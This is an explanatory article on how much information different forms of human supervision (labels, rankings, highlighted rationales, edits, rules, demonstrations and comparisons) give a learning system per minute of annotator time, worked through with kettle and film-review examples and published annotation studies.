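# How much a minute of human supervision teaches a machine: labels, reasons, counterexamples and constraints compared

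## Supervision formats and how to measure what a minute of each is worth

In supervised machine learning, a program (the learner) learns a task from the responses of people (the annotators). The usual response is a label, such as "spam" for an email or "healthy" for a scan. After enough labels, the learner can sort new emails or scans without help. The target is what the learner has to recover from the responses, which in the spam example is how the annotator would separate spam from other mail.

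A label omits most of what the annotator was thinking. Someone who marks a review as negative has usually noticed the complaint that makes it negative, and could point to it, rank the review against another, or name a word that is typical of negative reviews. Many learning algorithms can use such responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections, advice on single actions and free text among the kinds of feedback in use. Each kind of response is a supervision format. People's time is usually the main expense in all of them, so it makes sense to compare formats by how much a minute of each teaches the learner.

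### The formats, on one review

The task is to sort reviews into positive and negative. One review of a kettle reads, "Lovely colour, but the lid broke within a week."

| Format | What the annotator gives | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Negative" | This review |
| Comparison | "Less favourable than 'Boils fast, bit noisy'" | The order of two reviews |
| Rationale | A highlight over "the lid broke within a week" | The part of the review that supports the label |
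| Minimal edit | "Lovely colour, and the lid still fits after a year", now positive | The change that crosses the line |
| Rule | "A review containing 'broke' is negative" | Every review with that word |

Comparing two kettles shows which one the annotator ranks higher, but not where the cutoff for a recommendation lies, since both might deserve one. When an annotator compares two outputs of a model, such as two answers to the same question, the judgement is called a preference comparison. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on many of these judgements and then use its scores to train the first.

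A rationale can be a highlighted phrase, as here, or a reason in the annotator's own words. The edited review still mentions the colour and the lid, and changes only what happened to the lid. A model whose training data mentioned lids only in complaints would label the new version negative. The edited review is therefore a counterexample, meaning an example that the current model or a tempting shortcut gets wrong and that someone supplies to correct the error.

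The rule is a constraint, meaning a statement about many examples at once. Other constraints include "Never rely on the word 'colour'" and the written principles and rubrics that people use to judge a model's answers. A programmer can turn the rule into a labelling function, a small program that marks reviews containing "broke" as negative and abstains on the rest. It will mislabel "My old kettle broke and this one is a joy" and make the same mistake on every similar review.

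A worked solution to a mathematical problem has steps, unlike a kettle review, so an annotator can give either outcome supervision, which is feedback on the final answer only, or process supervision, which is a mark on each step.

### Bits, information and accuracy

The simplest way to size up a response is to count the answers the annotator could have given. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely; a choice among eight equally likely answers is three bits. When some answers are likelier than others the average falls, and the entropy gives the figure:

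H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. If nine in ten reviews are positive, a label holds 0.47 bits on average, because most labels are the expected answer.

By this count, the richer formats seem to carry far more information. The kettle review has nine words, so an annotator who highlights one unbroken phrase chooses from 45 possibilities, which gives up to 5.5 bits. The edit inserts about 25 characters. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English text holds about one bit per character, which puts the edit at about 25 bits.

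Most of those bits are useless to a learner. Whether the annotator highlights "lid broke" or "the lid broke within a week" is largely habit, and a learner gets the same information from "still fits" as from "has held up fine". Zheng and Meister run into this problem when measuring a typist's output, because timing the keystrokes more finely increases the measured entropy without changing the text. They address it by fixing a task and counting only the differences that change its outcome.

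Counting the points on a rating scale also overstates how much information a rating carries. A rating on a hundred-point scale can carry at most 6.6 bits. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* recounts experiments in which people identified stimuli drawn at random from a known set. They conveyed around 2.5 bits on average, equivalent to telling about six levels apart without error. Those were perceptual tasks, so the figure is only a guide to how finely people can grade a review.

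The value of a response to the learner depends on how far it narrows down the target. Suppose that a shop's reviews are negative exactly when they contain one particular word, and that there are sixteen equally likely candidates for that word ("broke", "leaked", "refund" and so on). The annotator reads a review containing eight of them. A correct label, whether positive or negative, rules out half the candidates, which is worth one bit. If the annotator also highlights the decisive word whenever it appears, a negative review reduces the sixteen candidates to one, which is worth four bits. A positive review has nothing to highlight, so it still gives one bit. Each case is equally likely, so the label and highlight together give 2.5 bits on average. Repeating a reliable label on the same review would add no information.

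The technical name for this quantity is mutual information:

I = H(response) − H(response | target)

In words, it is the uncertainty about what the annotator will answer, minus the annotator's noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the target. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to choose which questions to ask when teaching a program to tell positive words from negative ones. A neutral word like "table" makes a poor question. The answer is hard to predict only because annotators themselves waver, so hearing it hardly narrows down the target.

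More information does not guarantee a better model, because the training method may not use it. An ordinary text classifier has no input for a highlight, and a training method can discard most of what an annotator wrote. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges methods for training on written feedback by how much they compress it, from those that keep a whole critique to those that reduce a judgement to one number. The value of the same paragraph of feedback can therefore vary greatly with the method used.

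The practical test is accuracy at a fixed time budget. Annotators spend the same number of minutes on each format, and a learner trained on their responses is scored on examples it has not seen. Many studies instead report sample complexity, the number of responses a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. This measure favors slow formats because it counts a ten-second response and a two-minute response equally. Which format scores higher can also depend on the size of the budget, because a richer format often leads early and then loses its lead as the number of plain labels grows. The crossover point is the number of plain labels at which training on them alone catches up.

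The choice of test examples can also hide a benefit. If nearly every lid mentioned in the shop's reviews is broken, a learner that treats "lid" as a complaint will score well on more reviews from the same shop, and the time spent writing the counterexample will seem wasted.

### The information rate, and who pays for the reading

Dividing information by time gives the information rate:

R = I / E[time]

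Here I is the mutual information between the target and the response, and E[time] is the expected number of seconds the annotator takes. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues state the formula for any kind of cost and then use answering time. R applies to the next response and depends on what the learner already knows, so it is not constant for a given format. In the sixteen-word example, one successful highlight identifies the target, so every later response is worth zero.

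Reading takes most of the time for anything longer than a phrase. Zheng and Meister put ordinary reading speed at 28 to 45 characters a second, so a 350-character review takes about ten seconds to read. Suppose choosing the label takes two more seconds and highlighting a word takes another six. Labels alone then yield one bit every 12 seconds, or 5 bits a minute. Only half the reviews need a highlight, so adding it raises the average time per review to 15 seconds and the average yield to 2.5 bits, which doubles the rate to 10 bits a minute.

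The doubling depends on one person doing both jobs in a single reading. If a second annotator highlights the negative reviews later, that person has to reread them, which raises the average time per review to 20 seconds and lowers the rate to 7.5 bits a minute. A published time for a highlight therefore means little unless we know whether it includes reading the review.

A result from psychology suggests that this sharing may be the main source of a richer format's advantage. In 1952 the psychologist Hick timed people choosing among different numbers of options and found that reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of options, as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes. If supervision follows the same pattern, extra options take time in proportion to the bits they add, and a finer question yields more bits per minute only because the fixed reading time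 is spread over more bits. Hick's subjects were responding to lamps, though, and weighing up a review may not follow the same law.

### What noise does

So far the annotator has been infallible. Suppose instead that positive and negative reviews are equally common and the annotator is right with probability p, whichever kind comes up. The response on its own has an entropy of one bit. Someone who knew the true label would still be unsure whether the annotator had slipped, and that leftover uncertainty is

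H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so the label carries 1 − H(p) bits about the truth. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies an equivalent formula to each pixel of a picture, with p as the chance that the pixel matches the intended image.

A label's information content falls steeply as accuracy drops. At 99% accuracy a label carries 0.92 bits, at 90% it carries 0.53, at 73% only 0.16, and at 50% nothing. An annotator who spends 12 seconds on each review and gets 90% right delivers about 2.7 bits a minute, while one who skims each review in 5 seconds and gets 73% right delivers only 1.9.

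Having several annotators label the same review corrects some of these errors but takes more annotator time. If each annotator is 73% accurate and they err independently, a majority vote of three is right 82% of the time, and it takes seven to reach the 90% accuracy of the single careful annotator. Independence is a strong assumption, because annotators also share systematic errors. More votes don't remove these errors, which matter most when the model has more knowledge than the people supervising it.

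Labels also carry less information when the classes are unbalanced. If nine in ten reviews are positive, an annotator who is 90% accurate conveys 0.21 bits per label, compared with 0.53 when positive and negative reviews are equally common.

Usually nobody knows p, because nobody has the true labels. What a project can observe is agreement, the share of items on which independent annotators give the same response. Raw agreement misleads when one answer dominates, since two people who call nearly everything positive will agree nearly all the time. The usual correction is kappa:

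kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the annotators would agree if each gave answers at random but in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If two annotators agree on 85% of reviews and each calls half the reviews positive, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If they still agree on 85% but each calls 90% positive, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.17.

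Under the assumptions above (balanced labels, independent errors, equal skill), kappa equals (2p − 1)². Annotators who are 90% accurate would have a kappa of 0.64, and annotators who are 73% accurate would have a kappa of 0.21. Real projects break these assumptions, and a high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because two people with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

### Why bits do not travel between tasks

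How much a bit teaches a learner depends on how much information the target requires. One bit is a quarter of the information needed to identify the shop's decisive word, which takes four bits, but a much smaller share of what is needed to learn what makes an essay good. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of responses their learner needs, and this bound doubles when the learner uses twice as many dimensions to represent each item. Two people, one annotating words and the other photographs, could therefore provide the same number of bits per second while their learners improved at quite different speeds.

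The count also depends on what the learner already knows. The rule "a review containing 'broke' is negative" is valuable to a program that starts with no knowledge of English, but nearly worthless to a language model already trained on many complaints about broken goods. Rates from studies of small classifiers therefore need to be measured again for current models. Comparing two formats on the same task with the same learner is sound, and most general conclusions about formats have to rest on whether such comparisons agree across tasks and learners.

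The clock needs equal care. A fair total for n responses is

total time = setup + training + n × (reading + responding) + checking

Setup covers building the interface and writing the instructions, and training covers the annotators' practice. Half an hour of training adds 18 seconds to each response when an annotator gives a hundred of them, and under 2 seconds when the annotator gives a thousand, so a format that demands more training can be a poor choice for a small project but the best one for a large project. With rules, some of the time is easy to overlook. Typing the rule about "broke" takes a few seconds, but its author first had to read enough reviews to think of it, and then has to look through the reviews it matches for happy customers whose previous kettle broke. Someone also has to check that each edited review's label really flipped, ideally someone who did not write the edit.

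### A rough ceiling of 10 bits per second

Whatever the format, a person can respond only so fast. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements spanning most of a century and estimated the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word and one bit a character is 10 bits per second. A competitor who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded had to identify one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, which works out to 11.8 bits per second of inspection. A memory champion who learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits per second.

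The figure is a loose upper bound. The same survey gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Zheng and Meister note that the speech figure still includes much of the redundancy of language, and they consider many of their estimates accurate to within a factor of two.

At 10 bits per second, a person could convey 600 bits in a minute, but the labels in the example above conveyed only 5. Writing uses far more of that capacity. Volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words a minute on average, The New York Times (2024) reported. By the same calculation as for the typist, that is about 4 bits per second, or some 250 bits a minute. Estimates of throughput can't show how many of those bits concern the target.

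Neuroscientists disagree about what the estimate covers. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University objected in The New York Times that the calculation omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second", which *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites next to the original.

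For conscious tasks such as annotation, however, Sauerbrei found the case for a limit of 10 bits per second close to conclusive. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more relevant doubt. The estimates count only choices that show up in behaviour, through a natural body and a fixed task. It is still unknown whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, or how much faster it might be. If they do, an annotator's judgement of a review may contain more information than they could express at 10 bits per second. But when a format collects only one bit every 12 seconds, its small set of possible answers restricts the information collected long before that limit does.

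## Ranking and selecting against labelling, measured in bits per second

In their task of telling positive words from negative ones, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measured whether richer responses are worth the extra seconds. They compared three kinds of query:

- **Labelling:** the annotator sees one word and marks it positive or negative.
- **Selection:** the annotator sees a short list, picks the most positive word (or, about half the time, the most negative) and labels only that word.
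- **Ranking:** the annotator puts the whole list in order and places a bar between the positive and negative words, which labels them all.

Annotators also need to label the word they select, because the most positive word on a list may still be negative. On one of the study's example screens, the right answer is "bad", labelled negative.

### How an answer changes the learner's estimate

The program starts with an embedding, a ready-made table that turns each word into 300 numbers and gives similar numbers to words with similar uses. It has to learn a weight for each of the 300 numbers. A word's score is the weighted sum of its numbers, and the program calls the word positive if its score is above zero. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found that such scores rise roughly in a straight line with people's own ratings, both for words and for photographs. The program can therefore learn about the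 weights from the order in which people rank words.

People do not always pick the word with the highest score, so the model gives each item a probability:

P(item i is picked) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here s is the item's score relative to the annotator's noise, and the sum runs over every item on the list. Suppose four words have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The annotator picks the top word 64% of the time, the second 24%, the third 9% and the last 3%. A noisier annotator's scores lie closer together, so their choices are closer to chance. In this model, a ranking is a series of selections: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the best of two. With these scores, the annotator would get the whole order right only 31% of the time.

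After each answer, the program applies Bayes' rule:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely. An annotator has a 64% chance of picking "healthy" from the list under the first set and a 9% chance under the second. If the annotator picks that word, the probability of the first set rises from 50% to 88%. The real program works with continuous weights in 301 dimensions, so it approximates the probabilities with a Gaussian distribution. To build the next list, it draws a sample of plausible classifiers and adds words one at a time, choosing those on which the classifiers disagree most.

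### Fewer queries, but how many fewer minutes?

The table shows what the program needed to reach 75% accuracy, with four words on each list. The seconds per query and the numbers of queries come from Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, and multiplying them gives the total time.

| Query | Seconds per query | Queries needed | Total time | Maximum bits per query | Maximum bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
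| Label | 4.37 | 1,310 | 95 minutes | 1 | 0.23 |
| Selection | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes | 3 | 0.46 |
| Ranking | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes | 6.9 | 0.40 |

Ranking requires 85% fewer queries than labelling but only 42% less time. It requires 59% fewer queries than selecting but takes four minutes longer.

The table's figure of 6.9 bits for ranking four words is a correction. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues give a maximum of about 4.3 bits, which does not match their own formula. Four words have 24 possible orders, and the bar can go in any of five places, including above or below the whole list, so there are 120 possible answers and the maximum is log₂(120), or 6.9 bits. At 4.3 bits, a ranking could convey at most 0.25 bits per second, hardly better than a label. The corrected maximum rate is about 1.7 times the label's, and rankings did reach 75% accuracy about 1.7 times as fast as labels. The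 match is this close partly by luck, since real answers carry less information than the maximum.

### The best length for a list

For the timings, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited people online and gave them lists of two to eight words. Straight lines described the average times well:

selection time = 4.01 + 0.63n seconds
ranking time = −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

where n is the number of words. For selections, the straight line fitted better than the logarithmic curve that Hick's law predicts. This limits how long a selection list should be, because the bits grow at most with the logarithm of n while the time grows in proportion to n. The estimated information rate for selections was highest at three words. With ten words, the program learned more from each query but less from each minute.

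Each extra word adds more information to a ranking, because the person has to place it relative to all the others. The estimated information rate of ranking rose up to ten words, the longest list the study considered, and ranking ten words had the highest rate of all. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues cut learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone by choosing queries for their information rate, even though the program also used active learning to choose which words to have labelled.

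The ten-word result is an extrapolation, since nobody in the study ranked more than eight words. Based on the fitted line, ranking ten words would take 44 seconds. The best query also depends on the interface. When the researchers tried a different model of response times, selecting from two words was best.

The time of 4.37 seconds for a plain label also looks like an extrapolation. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues describe timing people only on selections and rankings, and 4.37 seconds is the average of the two fitted lines at a list length of one. If an annotator could instead label a word in 2.3 seconds, labels would take no longer than selections to reach 75% accuracy.

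### Simulated annotators and real ones

The response times came from people, but the answers behind the learning curves came from simulated annotators. For each word, the simulation drew a random score, using the average and spread of human ratings in an existing dataset, and based its answer on that score. It did not account for annotators becoming tired or less careful as they work through a list.

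Real participants seem to have found ranking harder. The study included check questions, each with two words and an answer meant to be obvious, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who missed one. Of 101 participants, 83 passed the checks for selection but only 63 passed those for ranking. If the totals included the discarded work, and everyone worked at the same pace, four-word selections would take 62 minutes instead of 51, and rankings would take 88 instead of 55. The study gives no failure rate for plain labels.

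Single words are also unusually quick to read. With 350-character reviews, each extra item would add about ten seconds of reading. Selecting one review from four would take at least 40 seconds and yield at most 3 bits, or 4.5 bits a minute, slightly less than the 5 bits a minute from labelling them one by one. Long items should lower the rate for ranking less, because ranking uses every item the annotator has read. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also simulated judgements of landscape photographs, where rankings of four reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer queries than labels. They timed people only on words, so the time saved on photographs is unknown.

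### One model for comparisons, demonstrations and the off switch

The same exponential rule is common in reward learning, where a robot or other program tries to learn how much a person wants each possible course of behaviour. Researchers call a course of behaviour a trajectory, and the function that scores it a reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single model covers many kinds of feedback. It treats each response as a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" translates each option into something the robot could do. The probability of a choice is proportional to

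exp(β × reward)

where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high β the person almost always chooses the best option.

The options in a comparison are the two trajectories on show, while those in a demonstration are all the trajectories the person could have shown. Even switching a robot off fits the model, because the person chooses between pressing the switch, which keeps the robot where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on. The robot therefore learns from a press that the person prefers it to stay where it is.

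Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person prefers a route around the rug to one over it, that choice rules out every reward function that favours the rug. But if both routes end at the goal, the comparison doesn't show whether reaching the goal matters. A demonstration does, because the person could have shown a route that ended elsewhere.

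That extra information depends on an assumption about which options the person considered. Someone making a comparison sees both options, but a demonstrator isn't shown every possible route. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot that assumes the wrong set of options may learn the wrong reward.

When one model covers every feedback format, a program can estimate how much information each format would give and ask for the most informative. When Jeon and colleagues tried this, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that, under its model of human choice, collecting demonstrations first and then actively choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. Intuitively, a robot can choose comparisons that address whatever the demonstrations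 left unclear, but it has much less control over what a demonstration will show.

### How the best format depends on the annotator's noise

Demonstrations are a poor starting point if the person demonstrates badly. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) used simulated people in a grid world to calculate how much information each format gives at different levels of rationality (β). Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was close to rational, but comparisons gave more when the person was very noisy, even though β was the same for both formats.

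The reason is the number of options. A very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of trajectories, many of which give little information about the reward. For a comparison, the robot can choose two trajectories that differ in exactly what it needs to learn about, so even an unreliable answer gives it some information. In practice the gap may be wider, because demonstrating a task is often harder than judging one, which makes demonstrations noisier.

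The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of β, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by one unit. A robot that assumes β = 1 calculates that this choice had a 27% chance under the true reward function, so the mistake counts only mildly against that function. A robot that assumes β = 5 puts the chance at 0.7% and nearly rules out the true function after one mistake. Underestimating β makes the robot slower to learn from correct answers.

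Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a small sample of seven people, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from each person's other answers improved learning from demonstrations, and helped especially when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The researchers did not account for the time and mental effort that each format takes, so their results concern bits per response rather than bits per second.

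*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback and added noise to each. In two simulated locomotion tasks, noise hurt ratings and comparisons more than demonstrations, the opposite of what Ghosal and colleagues' earlier result might suggest. Descriptions, which assign a value to a whole group of similar situations, held up best.

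Differences in method could explain the conflict. Ghosal and colleagues looked at the most informative comparison available, whereas Metz and colleagues used a fixed collection of comparisons. Metz and colleagues also trained their reward model to prefer each demonstration to random behaviour, which is usually correct even when the demonstration is clumsy. Comparisons therefore seem safer for noisy annotators mainly when the learner can choose what to compare. The case for descriptions is harder to judge, because the simulation computed them directly from the true rewards, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from people would be difficult.

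A comparison between two trajectories can also record how strongly the person prefers one. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) does this by replacing the plain choice, which gives at most one bit, with a slider. Wilde and colleagues proved that, without noise, the worst-case error with a slider is never larger than with a plain choice on the same questions. In two user studies with a robot that serves drinks, the slider also led to better learning. The person has to watch both trajectories in either format, so the extra information may take little extra time.

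### Letting the learner choose the format

The best format depends on the annotator and on what the learner has already learned, so several researchers have let the learner choose the format as it goes. This requires a way to weigh the information a question provides against the burden of asking it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses the same comparison to decide whether to ask anything at all. Its robot stops when the expected value of another question no longer outweighs the burden, such as the person's time, which can vary between questions.

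Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let a robot choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes/no judgements. Without costs, it usually asked for one demonstration, then comparisons. In a task without demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries, then comparisons. When the researchers added costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes/no judgement, the robot asked more yes/no questions. On average it learned better than robots restricted to one format, and better than one that always asked for three demonstrations before moving to comparisons. The teacher in these tests was simulated and always gave its best answer.

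INQUIRE divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, so it does not maximise bits per unit of cost. A demonstration has four times the cost of a yes/no judgement, but needs to provide only 1.9 times as much information to be chosen. The result also depends on the unit. If the costs were in minutes, converting them to seconds would reduce that 1.9 to 1.2, making demonstrations more attractive even though they would take the same amount of time. Dividing by the cost itself, as Martín-Urcelay and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

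*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a baseline method that chooses between asking about preferences and requesting a demonstration of a skill. It uses a scale factor to compare costs with information, so someone has to decide how much time a bit is worth. The baseline also scores each question by its most informative possible answer rather than the average over possible answers, which favours questions that only occasionally yield much information.

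People may also decline to answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) chooses among seven feedback formats using each format's probability of getting a response, its cost, and a bonus for formats the robot has rarely tried. The printed formula also divides by the information gained, which would favour the least informative formats. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes choosing the most informative format.

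In one set of simulations, corrections were the most efficient single format for teaching a robot to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase, but they required a person to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase task, so no fixed order was best for both.

The values these systems assign to human effort are much less certain than the formulas that use them. Fitzgerald and colleagues picked their four values as an example, and Anand and Saisubramanian assume that an expert or earlier interactions will supply theirs. In the word task, a difference of two seconds in the time per label erased the advantage of selection, so a learner with poor estimates could easily choose the wrong format.

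## Highlighted reasons in film reviews

Selection and ranking get more information from annotators by showing them more items, while asking for a rationale gets more from a single item that they already have to read to label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced rationales in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* and measured how long they take to provide. Their annotators classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film.

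The researchers expected highlights to help because a label doesn't show which words justify it. A film review is hundreds of words long, and a program given only the label "positive" has to compare many reviews to distinguish praise from plot summary. This difficulty is known as the credit assignment problem.

### Turning a highlight into a constraint

The classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. If the total is above zero, it calls the review positive. The reviews contained 17,744 different words and punctuation marks, so there were 17,744 weights to learn. Training tries to put each review on the correct side of zero with some room to spare:

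y(w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

Here x records which words the review contains, w holds the weights, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The slack, ξ, lets a review fall short of the target, but with a penalty.

To use a highlight, Zaidan and colleagues deleted the highlighted phrase and kept the rest of the review as a "contrast document". Suppose a positive review reads, "Long and loud, but the ending is superb", and the annotator highlights "the ending is superb". The contrast document is "Long and loud, but". The classifier should be more confident that the full review is positive than that the remainder is, by a margin μ:

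y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

where v is the contrast document and ξ is again a slack. Since each score is a sum, the words that appear in both versions cancel out. What remains is a requirement that "the", "ending", "is" and "superb" together count towards a positive verdict by at least a set amount. With the label alone, training could just as well give the credit to "loud".

The contrast document can still be positive. The annotator marked eight or nine phrases in a typical review, so removing one from a positive review usually leaves it positive, but less obviously so.

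One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them positive, and the team kept another 200 for testing. With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors, or about seven in a test set of 200.

The text outside the highlights was useful too. When Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. The contrast method works well because it uses the whole review and adds the annotator's hint about which phrases matter.

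### What the highlights cost

Four other people, two paid students and two of the researchers, took part in a timing study. Each labelled 50 reviews, highlighted phrases in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both on a third 50. The times below are per thousand characters of review.

| Annotator | Highlights per review | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
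| Student 1 | 5.0 | 15 s | 24 s | 1.6 |
| Student 2 | 10.1 | 7 s | 30 s | 4.5 |
| Researcher 1 | 6.5 | 9 s | 17 s | 1.9 |
| Researcher 2 | 11.4 | 25 s | 61 s | 2.4 |

For three of the four annotators, highlighting roughly doubled the time. The increase was larger for Student 2, who labelled extremely quickly but was not especially slow at highlighting. At 7 seconds per thousand characters, this student labelled more than three times as fast as the ordinary reading speed that Zheng and Meister give, so must have been skimming, while highlighting required a closer look. The extra time a rationale takes therefore depends on how carefully the annotator would have read without it. Skimming seems to have been good enough for the labels, since all four annotators got at least 92% of them right.

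The study also confirms that doing both jobs in one reading takes less time than doing them separately. Every annotator saved time, from 4% to 38%.

### Highlights against twice as many labels

If highlighting doubles the time per review, the fair comparison for a set of highlighted reviews is twice as many plain labels. Zaidan and colleagues didn't run this equal-time test, but their learning curves include the numbers needed for it. The last column below assumes the doubling and counts time in units of one plain label.

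| Reviews labelled | Of these, highlighted | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 2,400 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 3,200 |

For the same 1,600 units of time, highlights reach 89.3% and plain labels 88.5%. The gap is less than two reviews in the test set, and Zaidan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a significant advantage for highlights over extra documents.

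Highlighting only half of the 800 reviews looks like a better plan. It gives almost the same accuracy in three quarters of the time, and would take no longer than 1,600 plain labels even if highlighting tripled the time per review. For someone like Student 2, it would take as long as 2,200 plain labels, more than the whole dataset could supply. These estimates assume that the researcher who highlighted the training reviews worked at a similar pace to the people in the timing study.

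Annotators may also save time by highlighting fewer phrases in each review. When Zaidan and colleagues randomly dropped some highlights from every review, the results were much the same as when they dropped all the highlights from some reviews. They suspect that a "lazy" annotator, who marks only the most noticeable phrases, would be more useful per minute than a thorough one. Dropping highlights at random can't test this, because the most noticeable phrases may also be the most useful.

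*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), a follow-up that looked at much smaller training sets, replaced the contrast documents with a statistical model of how a person decides what to highlight. A word that strongly supports the label is more likely to be highlighted, and separate parameters describe habits such as marking long phrases or stopping at a full stop. Training fits the word weights to both the labels and the highlights. The word "succeeds", for example, got a positive weight that made its odds of being highlighted in a positive review seven times those of a neutral word.

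With 100 training reviews, labels alone gave between 70% and 73% accuracy, depending on the annotator, and adding highlights gave between 74% and 77%. Zaidan and Eisner wrote that the benefit of highlights justified the extra time, but they didn't compare 100 highlighted reviews with 200 plain labels either. Their results suggest that each doubling of the training set added about four points, since plain labels averaged 62% accuracy with 20 reviews and 71% with 100. By comparison, highlights added 2.5 points with 20 reviews and 4.5 points with 100.

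By this estimate, an annotator with time for only 40 labels should spend it all on labels, while at 100 reviews labels and highlights are about equally good uses of the time. At 800 reviews, the earlier study's figures favour highlights, which added 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 for doubling the labels. This is the reverse of the usual crossover, and it seems to have happened because additional plain labels were by then improving results less. The evidence is weak because it combines two training methods and some of the differences amount to only one or two test reviews.

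### Marking while reading and explaining afterwards

Giving a reason with a label can take much less than twice as long as giving the label alone. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version the workers only gave a judgement, and in another they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Experienced workers took 27 seconds on average without the excerpt and 29 seconds with it.

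These people had completed at least 20 tasks. They made up only 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. Newcomers took longer to get used to the excerpt version. The workers also had just one passage to find, whereas the film annotators marked between five and eleven phrases per review. Judging a page already involves finding a supporting passage, so copying it takes only a moment more. Marking passages in a chatbot's answer while reading it could add little time for the same reason.

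The excerpts improved the judgements even when McDonnell and colleagues ignored the excerpts' content. A single worker's accuracy against expert judgements rose from 65% to 80%, and kappa from 0.61 to 0.79. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the information in one judgement rises from 0.07 to 0.28 bits, and the rate from 0.15 to 0.58 bits a minute.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent, however. Without excerpts, a majority of five workers was right 86% of the time and kappa was 0.61, so individual workers must have been right at least 73% of the time. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 85% with excerpts. At those minimums, an excerpt multiplies the information rate by a little over two instead of nearly four, which is still a large gain for two seconds of work.

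McDonnell and colleagues suggest that requiring an excerpt removes the temptation to cheat, because finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes as much work as doing the task honestly. Careless workers may instead have avoided the longer task, which paid the same five cents. In that case, requiring an excerpt would help little in a project that already has conscientious annotators.

Explaining a decision afterwards takes far longer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The annotators later watched a replay of their own screen and explained their reasoning aloud. Judgements took 56 or 57 seconds on average, and explanations took 275 to 309 seconds. In the time it takes to make and explain one judgement, an annotator could make about six without explanations.

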